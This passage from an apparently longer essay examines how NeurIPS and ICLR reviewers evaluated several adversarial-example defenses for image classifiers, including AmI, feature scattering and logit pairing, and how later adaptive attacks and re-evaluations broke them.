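| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | Few pixels, by any amount | 91–95% | 65–68% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | The whole image, by a small total distance | 99% | 50–60% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | Every pixel, by a small amount | 97–100% | 37–42% |
| FGSM | Every pixel, in one gradient step | 91% | 36% |
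| BIM | Every pixel, in several small gradient steps | 90% | 20% |

AmI averaged 94 percent and feature squeezing averaged 55 percent. AmI wrongly rejected 9.91 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 23.32 percent for feature squeezing. On 1,000 photographs from another collection, AmI's false positive rate was 8.97 percent.

None of the seven attacks took AmI into account. Tao and colleagues also gave no threat model or perturbation bound, so readers could not tell how large a change the detector was supposed to handle.

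### The three reviews

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) received three favorable reviews, which NeurIPS published. None of the reviewers asked for a threat model or for a test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

Reviewer 1 found the ideas "insightful" and mainly doubted that they would extend beyond faces to domains where the useful attributes are less obvious. The reviewer also asked about the detector's robustness, but only to a different choice of attributes. In the published paper, Tao and colleagues tested this by leaving out one attribute at a time. Because detection rates mostly fell by less than 5 percent, they concluded that AmI was robust. They did not discuss the false positive rate, which rose from 9.91 percent to between 18 and 27 percent.

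Reviewer 2 wrote the most detailed review, which covers overlapping attributes such as glasses and beards, the human labor needed to label them, and the paper's loose use of the word "causality". Reviewer 2 also asked why strengthening the witnesses without weakening the other neurons failed against patches and glasses, where it caught only 8 to 19 percent of attacks. This was the closest any reviewer came to asking why an attack succeeds or fails.

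Reviewer 3 wanted more precise language and thought the paper would interest people if the method could be made scalable. The reviewer described the experiments as sufficient, and disclosed being "not an expert on adversarial methods" and having lowered their confidence score for that reason. After the authors agreed to change the wording, Reviewer 3 did not change the overall score.

The conference had asked for much of what these reviews contain. NIPS's *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018) told reviewers to judge quality, clarity, originality and significance, and to prefer papers that explore new territory over small improvements. The guidelines have no special instructions for security claims. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1, an educated guess, to 5, absolute certainty. The published reviews omit these ratings, so it isn't clear how low Reviewer 3's rating was or whether the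 area chair gave the review less weight.

A specialist could have checked the paper against advice published six months before the NeurIPS deadline. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten detectors and advised researchers on how to test new ones. Tao and colleagues followed much of this advice. They used strong attacks, reported false positives, tested on something harder than handwritten digits and released their code. But they did not follow the advice to show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it, and they cited the 2017 paper only in a list of attacks. Carlini and Wagner had also suggested reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. AmI's false positive rate was nearly ten times that, and no reviewer objected.

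Reviewer 3's disclosure is direct evidence that one of the paper's three reviewers lacked expertise in attacks. The evidence about the other two is weaker, because they may have known the literature and not applied it, or raised the question in the private discussion. The case also can't show how common such panels are. It is well known because the defense failed, and reviewers with no more expertise may have reviewed papers that turned out to be sound.

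Even an expert reviewer might not have kept the paper out, because the authors might have responded to a request for an adaptive attack with one too weak to succeed.

### Carlini's attack

The abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, is one word, "No." The AmI paper gave no perturbation bound, so Carlini asked its authors, who said they had meant 0.01. He kept to that bound, which is about a third of the usual 8/255.

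However, a single bound of this kind can't describe the paper's own tests, because the patch, glasses and ℓ0 attacks may change some pixels by much more than 0.01. A reviewer who asked for a threat model would have exposed this problem too.

Carlini attacked the original network and ignored the altered copy. He picked a wrong label at random and made a high-confidence adversarial example for it. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the wrong label has the highest score. A high-confidence attack continues until that label leads every other by a chosen margin, κ:

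$$Z_t-\max_{i\neq t}Z_i\ \geq\ \kappa,$$

where $Z_t$ is the network's score for the wrong label. If the wrong label leads by 10.1 to 10.0, a small change inside the network can easily reverse the order. A lead of 30 to 10 is more likely to survive in AmI's second copy, which has the same weights. Athalye's team had used high-confidence examples against the LID detector a year earlier.

Carlini then checked whether both networks gave the same wrong answer. If they didn't, he picked another label and tried again. He always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. He therefore reported a detection rate of 0 percent, which is lower than the 9.9 percent of ordinary photographs that AmI rejects.

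The 0 percent figure needs some care, because Carlini counted only the final image from each series of attempts. Any detector scores zero on this measure if the attacker can keep trying until something gets through. The number of attempts is more informative. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, a median of 25 would mean

$$(1-p)^{25}\approx\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad p\approx 0.027.$$

On that assumption, about 97 percent of single attempts failed, close to the detection rate Tao and colleagues claimed for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack. Some attempts may have failed because the image did not fool even the original network, in which case AmI's detection rate was lower. The two papers may therefore agree about how AmI handles a single image, but Carlini also considered an attacker who retries.

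In a white-box setting, retrying is easy because the attacker can run both networks on their own computer and submit only the image that passes. An attacker without a copy of AmI would have to test images on the real system, where two dozen rejected photographs might raise an alarm.

For the same reason, Carlini went too far in concluding that AmI fails "even when the attacker is oblivious to existence of the defense". He ignored the defense when making each image but used its output to choose which image to keep. An oblivious attacker would have no reason to retry after fooling the original network. The attack still breaks AmI under the usual white-box assumption.

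The attack was also untargeted, so any wrong name counted as a success. Most of the tests in the AmI paper were targeted. So is the paper's example of someone fooling a face ID system to unlock a device, since the attacker must pass for the owner. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to be far more efficient, but he didn't build one. He admitted in a footnote that he hadn't wanted to use Caffe, the software AmI was written in.

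### The authors' response and a later re-examination

The bound of 0.01 appears to be Tao and colleagues' only recorded response. A November 2025 copy of their code repository still presents the paper and offers a version for PyTorch, a newer software framework, but does not mention the attack or the bound. The conference's page for the paper still carries the 94 percent claim without a correction.

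The released code did allow other people to check the results. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, who were not among AmI's authors, could not reproduce the claimed rates with β at 60. They got the published figures only by choosing a different β for each attack:

| Attack | Claimed | Reproduced at β = 60 | β that matched the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
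| Patch, first label | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next label | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first label | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next label | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A real detector can't be tuned this way, because its operator doesn't know which attack will be used. If these results are right, AmI had a problem unrelated to informed attackers, and a reviewer could have found it by running the code.

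Ma and Ye suspected that the original authors had tuned β for each attack. The match is weak evidence for that. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more and makes the two networks disagree more often, so some value of β would probably match almost any claimed rate. Ma and Ye also found that results varied with the operating system and software framework, which could explain part of the gap, but they tested this on only a handful of images.

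They then tested whether a smaller β would stop Carlini's attack. An earlier preprint, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), had claimed that AmI could detect the attack with different settings, but Qian Ma withdrew it after nine days. In the 2025 paper, Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to make 6,705 images. At β = 60, three of them fooled both networks in the same way. At β = 5, AmI caught all three, which Ma and Ye reported as a 100 percent detection rate.

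Their full counts are much less encouraging:

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that did not fool the original network | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of these, rejected by AmI | 10 (0.2%) | 4,948 (92%) |
| Images that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
| Of these, rejected by AmI | 10 (77%) | 1,320 (100%) |

At β = 5, AmI rejected 92 percent of the images from failed attacks. Although these were not untouched photographs, Ma and Ye themselves classed such rejections as false positives. A detector that rejects nearly every image will also catch successful attacks.

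The column for β = 60 is also incomplete. Ma and Ye counted only 4,264 of the 6,705 images, which they described as the successful attacks, although nearly all of these left the original network's answer unchanged. That network's answers don't depend on β, so about 1,300 images that fooled it must be missing from the column, and the 77 percent figure means little.

Ma and Ye also wrongly criticized Tao and colleagues for testing only on adversarial images and overlooking false positives, even though the AmI paper reports false positive rates for two collections of ordinary photographs. They did not measure that rate at β = 5 or test the setting against an attack designed to fool both networks at once.

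## NeurIPS 2019 defenses accepted despite reviewers' doubts

In 2018, none of AmI's reviewers asked whether it would survive an informed attacker. In 2019, all three NeurIPS reviewers of a paper on a defense called feature scattering noticed a standard sign of gradient masking. The authors replied that part of a table was wrong, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. About three months after the conference, the defense's accuracy was 37 percent under a stronger test, compared with the 61 percent reported in the paper.

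### How feature scattering works

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, proposed a new way to make the altered images used in adversarial training. The usual method alters each image separately, in the direction that most increases the loss for its true label. Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid label leaking, which happens when the alterations follow the labels so closely that the network learns to predict the label from the alteration instead of the picture.

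Their method alters a whole batch of images together and doesn't use the labels. The network $f$ turns each image into a list of scores. Pairing a clean image $x_i$ with an altered image $x'_j$ has a cost, which is high when their scores point in different directions. The distance between the clean batch and the altered batch is the cost of the cheapest matching:

$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left(1-\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}\right),$$

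where $T_{ij}$ is the weight of the match between $x_i$ and $x'_j$. The method moves the pixels one step, within the bound, to make this distance larger. The network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. Zhang and Wang also used heavy label smoothing, which teaches the network to give the true label only part of the probability and spread the rest over the other labels.

They reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255:

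| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with a margin loss, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 85.7% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 91.2% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The two attacks differ only in the loss. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the true label. The second uses the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels, a loss that Carlini and Wagner had popularized.

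### The reviewers' objections

In the submitted version, adversarial images made on an undefended network cut the model's accuracy to 59.7 percent, while the strongest white-box attack left it at 60.6 percent. As with thermometer encoding, the weaker attacker had done better. NeurIPS (2019) published all three reviews, and each reviewer objected to this. Reviewer 1 pointed out that Mądry's model keeps 86 percent accuracy against images made on an undefended network. (Reviewer 2 stated the warning sign backwards in one sentence, but had the figures the right way round in the sentence before.)

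Reviewer 1 also objected that the two losses in the table gave results 8 points apart on the paper's model after 100 steps. On most models, including Mądry's, the two give similar results by then. The reviewer called the evaluation "suspect" and gave the paper a 5.

Reviewer 2 leaned towards rejection for three more reasons. The attacks stopped at 100 steps even though accuracy was still falling, the paper didn't make clear whether the attacks had restarted from several random points, and Zhang and Wang hadn't tried any attack that works without gradients. The paper's results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, support the first objection. Their model's accuracy fell from 62.9 percent after 20 steps to 52.0 percent after 100, while the accuracy of Mądry's model fell by only 2 points.

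Reviewer 3 was impressed by the results but thought the label smoothing was unusually strong and asked what would happen without it. The reviewer also found it "very hard to judge whether the evaluation is done correctly" and urged the authors to release their models.

These are the questions an experienced attacker would ask. The reviewers also examined the mathematics, and agreed during the discussion that Theorem 1 was meaningless because it relied on a notion of "coupled" inputs that Zhang and Wang had not defined.

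### The authors' reply

Zhang and Wang apologized and explained that they had mistakenly entered white-box results for three of the black-box figures. They had found the error after the deadline. The corrected accuracy was about 89 percent on adversarial images made using an undefended network and about 80 percent on those made using a second copy of the defended network.

The explanation does not fully account for the 0.9-point gap between the 59.7 percent and the 60.6 percent in the main table. If both came from the same white-box attack on the same model, they should nearly match, because Zhang and Wang's repeated runs of longer attacks differed from one another by at most 0.3 points. The 59.7 percent may have come from another trained copy of the model. None of the reviewers mentioned the gap in their published updates. The corrected figures are believable, since 89 percent is close to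 what Reviewer 1 had quoted for Mądry's model.

The correction removed a warning sign but provided little evidence of robustness, because black-box attacks of this kind do little against most adversarially trained models, as Reviewer 1 had noted.

The rest of the reply also settled less than it seemed to:

- Zhang and Wang ran the attacks for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 66.4 percent with cross-entropy and 58.8 percent with the margin loss. They wrote that the gap between the losses was smaller under stronger attacks, but it had shrunk only from 8.0 to 7.6 points. They put the rest down to the nature of their model.
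- They added an attack that works without gradients, and the model kept 89.9 percent accuracy. It scores 90.0 percent on unaltered images, so the attack had achieved almost nothing.
- Without label smoothing, the model's accuracy fell to 35.3 percent, well below the 44.8 percent of Mądry's model. With smoothing at the level used in the paper it was 68.4 percent, while the same smoothing raised Mądry's model by about 1 point.

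The last result should have raised the question of whether smoothing was weakening the attacks rather than improving the model, since smoothing changes the scores that an attack's loss depends on. Zhang and Wang saw smoothing as a natural part of the method because they thought scattering the features should go with scattering the labels.

### The restart mistake

PGD can find different perturbations from different random starting points, so evaluators often run it several times. Zhang and Wang ran it five times over the whole test set and reported the lowest accuracy from any single run. Reviewer 3 noticed that this is the wrong calculation. An attacker needs only one successful run per image, and that run can differ between images.

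Suppose the test set has two images and the evaluator runs the attack twice.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Worst result for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | right | wrong | wrong |
| Image B | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The lowest accuracy in any single run is 50 percent, but the attacker can fool the model on both images, so the model's robust accuracy is 0 percent. Reporting the lowest single-run accuracy can overstate robustness in this way but never understate it.

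Zhang and Wang had also reported a tiny difference between their best and worst runs. But even identical totals, as in the example above, don't show that the same images failed each time.

### Acceptance and the AutoAttack re-test

Reviewer 1 raised the score from 5 to 7, largely because the authors had explained the black-box figures. The reviewer was still uneasy that they had missed such an obvious check, but cited their promise to release the code as a major reason for not dwelling on it. Reviewer 1 did not mention the 8-point gap between the losses again in the update. Reviewer 2 moved to acceptance but wrote that the concern about gradient-free attacks was "not fully addressed", since the attack in the reply seemed weak, and recommended a stronger one from 2018. Reviewer 3 kept the same score on condition that the authors released their code, and offered to test the model privately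 if they preferred.

The area chair's summary, which NeurIPS also published, encouraged the authors to release the code and models, correct the black-box results, fix the restarts and add gradient-free attacks. The final paper has the corrected table and no longer has the theorem. Its main text has no results with restarts or from a gradient-free attack.

In March 2020, Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein tested the original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained models with the defense authors' code. AutoAttack counts a defense as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, which is the rule Reviewer 3 had asked for.

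| Attack | Accuracy left, feature scattering | Accuracy left, Mądry's model |
|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD with cross-entropy | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Improved PGD, aimed at each wrong label in turn | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| All four together | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering, which had appeared to beat Mądry's method by 15 points, was 7 points worse. The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other on Mądry's model but up to 27 points apart on feature scattering. Reviewer 1 had noticed a smaller gap of this kind between the two losses.

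The attack in the fourth row used a new loss. For a chosen wrong label $t$, it maximizes

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)},$$

where $z_y$ is the score for the true label and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. The top line is the lead that the attacker has to overcome. Dividing by the spread of the scores means that multiplying them all by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so a network can't spoil the attack just by producing very large or very small scores. Choosing the label mattered too. A similar loss without a chosen label, run with five restarts, left accuracy at 48.96 percent.

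Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, also did better than the cross-entropy attack on feature scattering. The reviewers' suspicion was therefore correct, although the table that prompted it was wrong. But Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to only 1.5 points below the published figure, so the headline claim would have looked nearly right if the authors had run a gradient-free attack of that strength for Reviewer 2. A request to aim PGD at each wrong label would probably have been more useful, but nobody on the panel made one, although targeted attacks were common by 2019.

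Feature scattering was an unusually bad case. Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of the 49 models without random components, but by more than 10 points for only 13 of them. The baseline the reviewers saw in the paper was also unreliable. The accuracy of two models from the bilateral training paper, also by Zhang and Wang, fell from 58.6 to 29.35 percent and from 66.9 to 26.93 percent.

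A shortage of qualified reviewers does not easily explain this acceptance. The panel recognized gradient masking, knew how restarts should work and could tell a weak gradient-free attack from a strong one. But they could not run anything on the model themselves, and every new figure came from Zhang and Wang, whose first table had been wrong. Pressing them further might have made up for some of this, because their reply showed that the gap between the losses had barely moved. The reviewers instead relied on other researchers to check the model, and this worked, but only after the paper was in the proceedings. On their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang still attribute the robustness to "model improvement instead of gradient masking".

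### A detector with two opposing tests

Another NeurIPS 2019 paper drew requests for stronger attacks, and there the area chair's summary passed over them. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed a detector based on two properties of ordinary photographs. Random noise rarely changes how a network labels them, yet a deliberate attack can change the label in a few steps. The detector tests for both:

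1. It adds random noise to the image and rejects the image if the network's probabilities shift too much.
2. It runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects the image if the attack needs too many steps to change the label.

An ordinary adversarial image lies just inside the region of the wrong label, so noise can push it back out, and the first test catches it. An attacker can avoid this by moving the image deeper into that region, but then the second test should find it too hard to dislodge. Yu and colleagues attacked the detector with a loss designed for both tests. They claimed to catch at least 49 percent of adversarial images on ImageNet while wrongly rejecting 20 percent of ordinary ones. Earlier detectors had caught none under the same conditions. (A detector that rejected one image in five at random would have caught 20 percent.)

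NeurIPS (2019) published three reviews of this paper as well. Reviewer 1 liked it but wanted more attacks aimed at the detector. The reviewer suggested the boundary attack, which uses only the model's final decisions and is easy to adapt to a detector. The reviewer also objected to the paper's use of BPDA, arguing that the loss had an ordinary gradient and didn't need an approximate one.

Reviewer 2 asked what would stop an attacker from treating the detector as a black box and generating images until one passed. Carlini had broken AmI in much this way a few months earlier. Reviewer 3 criticized the grammar and asked why images near a decision boundary should count as adversarial, although the second test does the opposite.

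In a summary that NeurIPS also published, the area chair called it "a good paper" with a reasonably extensive comparison to earlier detectors. The area chair suggested adding only a discussion of one more detector.

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among the thirteen defenses they attacked in 2020. They noticed that at one bound the original paper's attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32 percent of the time with a margin loss. As with feature scattering, a large gap between the success rates with two losses was a clue. In the code, they found that the paper's version of PGD left out the sign operation, which makes every pixel move by the full step size. Without it, each step scales with the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the network is confident, so the attack barely changes the image.

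The detector's second test counted steps with the same version of PGD, so leaving out the sign weakened the defense as well as its evaluation. Yu's team told the attackers that the omission was deliberate.

The attackers dropped the complicated loss. They first made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ with standard PGD, then blended it with the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x.$$

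At α = 0 the image is the original photograph, and at α = 1 it is deep in the wrong region and fails the second test. Some blend between the two often has the wrong label and passes both tests. Trying 1,000 values of α was slow and sometimes missed the right one, which could be below 0.0001, whereas evenly spaced values would be 0.001 apart. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, narrows it to less than 0.0001 in 14 steps. If a search failed, the attackers made a new $x'$ and started again.

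This attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 percent on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. Reviewer 2 had come close to describing this attack in a question.

The attackers also made two mistakes in describing this work. They accepted that two parts of the authors' loss had no usable gradient, although Reviewer 1 had correctly said that one can compute a gradient through a gradient step. They also reversed the binary search rule, writing that the lower limit on α should be raised when the image is too deep in the wrong region, which would push it deeper. Neither mistake affects the result if the code they ran and released has the rule right.

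### Error-correcting output codes

A third paper was accepted because of new results in the authors' reply. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, by Verma and Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory, borrows a method that communications engineers use to protect messages from noise. Each possible message gets a codeword that differs from all the others in many digits, so a few errors still leave the received word closer to the right codeword than to any other.

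Verma and Swami gave each image class a codeword and trained several small networks to produce a few digits each. The defense chooses the class whose codeword best matches the combined output. In the 32-digit version, any two codewords differ in 16 places, so the defense can correct up to seven wrong digits. But this doesn't limit how many digits an attacker can flip with one small change to the image.

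The submission had no results on CIFAR-10. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published, two reviewers asked for some, and one of them, Reviewer 3, also wanted stronger attacks from the public leaderboard for Mądry's models. In their reply, Verma and Swami reported that their model kept 55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of the leading attacks on that leaderboard, compared with about 44 percent for Mądry's.

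Reviewer 1 raised their score to 8. Reviewer 3 also raised theirs, describing the difference as "10% (!)". In the summary published by NeurIPS, the area chair found the results very promising, "especially in the rebuttal for CIFAR10".

Those figures came from a model with 16-digit codes that had not finished training, and Verma and Swami expected it to improve. In the published paper, the 16-digit ensemble was 51.4 percent accurate under the same attack. The two models may not have been identical, since the published one was also more accurate on unaltered images. Still, the advantage that had persuaded the reviewers shrank from about 10 points to about 7. The ensembles with longer codes reached about 54 percent.

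The leaderboard attack had a more serious limitation. It was strong, but other researchers had developed it for a different kind of defense, Mądry's models, which produce ordinary outputs. No reviewer asked for an attack designed against the codes. Reviewer 2 knew coding theory well and doubted that longer codewords would help at all, because the final layer might amplify small changes by as much as the code separated the classes. This reviewer questioned why the defense should work but not how the authors had tested it.

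The published paper contains evidence against its own claim. Verma and Swami argued that their model couldn't be masking gradients, because its accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once the bound reached 0.5. They explained that at this bound an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every digit into the same gray square. A classifier would then give every digit the same label, so it couldn't be right much more than 10 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the paper's graph shows accuracy of nearly 40 percent at that bound, which means the attack failed on images that it could have defeated by turning them gray.

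On the same digits, a 16-digit model scored 99.48 percent without an attack and 100 percent under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack may have used a smaller sample, but it evidently caused no errors.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to arithmetic. The defense squashed each network's output into a narrow range, took a logarithm, converted the result to probabilities, and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. Squashing alone can erase a gradient. The standard squashing function is

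$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\left(1-\sigma(z)\right).$$

For z = 20, σ is about 0.999999998. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is exactly 0.

The attackers removed the squashing and the extra logarithm and switched to a margin loss. These changes cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20 percent at a perturbation bound of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts, making 45 attempts per image, and counted a success at any step of an attempt. Accuracy fell below 5 percent, compared with the 57 percent Verma and Swami had reported.

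In *On the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2020) also found that rather small changes to the input could defeat this type of defense when the white-box attack was carried out properly. The idea may still have some value. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned the networks and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles against adaptive attacks.

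### The thirteen defenses and their authors' responses

Of the thirteen defenses, six came from ICLR, four from ICML, and three from NeurIPS, including the detector and the output codes. Tramèr and colleagues chose only papers accepted at one of these conferences, because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had thought the work interesting and sound.

The attackers used only known techniques, so a reviewer in 2019 could in principle have asked for any of them by name. But it would have been hard to know which one to ask for, because no single technique would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

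One of the ICLR papers, on asymmetrical adversarial training, shows how hard that is even for specialists. Its authors used one detector for each class and attacked the complete system with a loss written for it. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to hold, and wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right".

The flaw was in one line of the loss function for the authors' attack. To get past the defense, an image has to satisfy only the detector for the label that the classifier gives it. Once the authors' attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if that detector was for a different class from the one the classifier had chosen. The attack could therefore use up the permitted change to the image on a detector that didn't matter. When the attackers targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30 to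 11 percent, with the detectors wrongly rejecting 5 percent of ordinary images.

If some of the most experienced attackers in the field expected this defense to survive, a reviewer with the same knowledge could easily have accepted it. The attackers changed their minds after studying the loss closely and running a better attack with the authors' pretrained detectors. Most reviewers don't have time to do this, and often they don't have the model either. The expertise explanation fits the output codes paper better, because none of its reviewers asked for an attack on the codes themselves, and the 40 percent figure was a visible contradiction.

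The attackers had offered all thirteen groups of authors code or adversarial images to check. The twelve confirmations they received strongly support the breaks, because these authors knew their own defenses and had reason to look for errors. But a private confirmation does not correct the published paper, and the proceedings copy of Verma and Swami's paper still has the 57 percent figure and the argument that the model does not mask gradients.

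### How NeurIPS reviewed the attack paper

NeurIPS accepted the attack paper by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. Its reviewers did not doubt that the attacks broke the defenses, but they disagreed about how much the paper added.

Reviewer 2, who claimed a long record in security research, thought the attack paper was important because it "shows the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". This reviewer also made the strongest complaint about its rigor. The researchers had described their threat model as white-box without specifying exactly what the attacker could see, such as gradients, scores or training data. The reviewer added that security researchers use the term differently and would not take the paper seriously until it was more precise.

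Reviewer 3's main doubt was about significance, because earlier papers had already shown that many defenses fail against stronger attacks and this paper's techniques were not new. Lack of novelty is a common reason to mark a paper down, but the main finding here was that known techniques were enough to break thirteen accepted defenses. The original reviewers of those defenses might therefore reasonably have been expected to object.

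Reviewers 1 and 3 asked how the attack paper compared with AutoAttack, which had appeared a few weeks after the paper's first version. Reviewer 3 also asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed an attack designed by hand. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the same defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team had broken completely. Both reviewers later wrote that the team's reply had dealt with most of their concerns.

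Reviewer 3 also suggested describing only a few of the most interesting defenses in the main text, to leave room for full explanations. That would have made the paper easier to learn from, but it would also have hidden the fact that the attackers reported on every defense they had chosen, which is one of the paper's strengths.

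## Public comments on OpenReview and withdrawn papers

ICLR lets outsiders comment publicly on submissions through OpenReview before it decides whether to accept them, a chance they didn't have with feature scattering at NeurIPS. Someone who breaks a defense before the decision might persuade the reviewers to reject the paper or the authors to withdraw it.

The defense paper "Adversarial Logit Pairing" appeared as a preprint in 2018, and its critics responded with papers of their own. "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" (GAIRAT), another defense paper, went through ICLR's open review process, and the conference chose it for a talk.

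### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow posted *Adversarial Logit Pairing* in March 2018, six weeks after Athalye's team broke the ICLR defenses. Their main claim was that their method raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5 to 27.9 percent, with perturbations limited to 16/255, twice the usual bound.

A logit is the score a network gives to a label before it turns the scores into probabilities. Logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wrote the training objective as

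$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,D\left(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\right),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, δ is the adversarial change, $f$ gives the logits, $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of logits are, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

Mądry's adversarial training lowers the loss on adversarial images. The objective Kannan's team used lowers the loss on unaltered images and uses adversarial images only to bring the two sets of logits closer together. The team also trained with targeted attacks, which push an image toward one chosen wrong label.

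They also tested with targeted attacks, citing a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues for ImageNet. Athalye, now a co-author of the re-evaluation, and his colleagues objected that the recommendation was meant for attackers. Forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any mistake, which makes it a stronger result for an attacker but means that a defender who stops only targeted attacks has achieved less.

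Engstrom and colleagues nevertheless kept to the targeted threat model for their main result. They first ran the defenders' own evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent and made the network give the label they had chosen for 98.6 percent of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent.

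Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why 20 steps of PGD had been too few. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier near the image, so PGD needed more steps to reach an adversarial example that still existed. A reviewer could have found this from a graph of accuracy against the number of steps, without a new attack.

### The authors' reply and a second re-evaluation

According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan et al., who proposed logit pairing, privately acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Kannan et al. were still investigating those models when the re-evaluation appeared in July 2018.

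Strictly speaking, the attack broke the released model, not the one that produced the 27.9 percent figure. But if 20 steps were too few to test the released model, a 20-step test is also poor evidence that the unreleased models are robust. The re-evaluation did not address the paper's black-box results. In one of these, Kannan's team attacked a leading black-box defense on ImageNet and cut its accuracy from 66.6 to 47.1 percent, a result that doesn't depend on whether logit pairing works as a defense.

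Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found a larger gap in the re-evaluation. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, they noted that Engstrom's team had tested a single model trained on clean examples, whereas Kannan's team mainly recommended combining logit pairing with training on half clean and half adversarial images. Mosbach's team trained that version and several others, and also tested another released model, which Kannan's team had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

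| Model on Tiny ImageNet | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial training | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial training with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Full adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

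The released model did best under the short attack and worst under the long one. Logit pairing seemed to help when half the training images were adversarial. With full adversarial training, it added 0.2 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points.

Kannan's team had also proposed clean logit pairing, which pairs up unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which keeps the logits small. Both need less computation because they don't use adversarial examples during training. Mosbach and colleagues found no real robustness in either. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 70.6 percent accuracy under PGD with default settings. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0 percent, and 10,000 random restarts reduced it to 5.0 percent.

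The researchers used 10,000 restarts because, for some images, only a rare starting point worked. If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single run will usually fail, but 10,000 runs will all fail only about 0.005 percent of the time. On MNIST, they could be certain from the loss alone that a run had succeeded if the loss exceeded −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Above that value, the network gives the true label a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the nine other digits must have a probability above 0.1.

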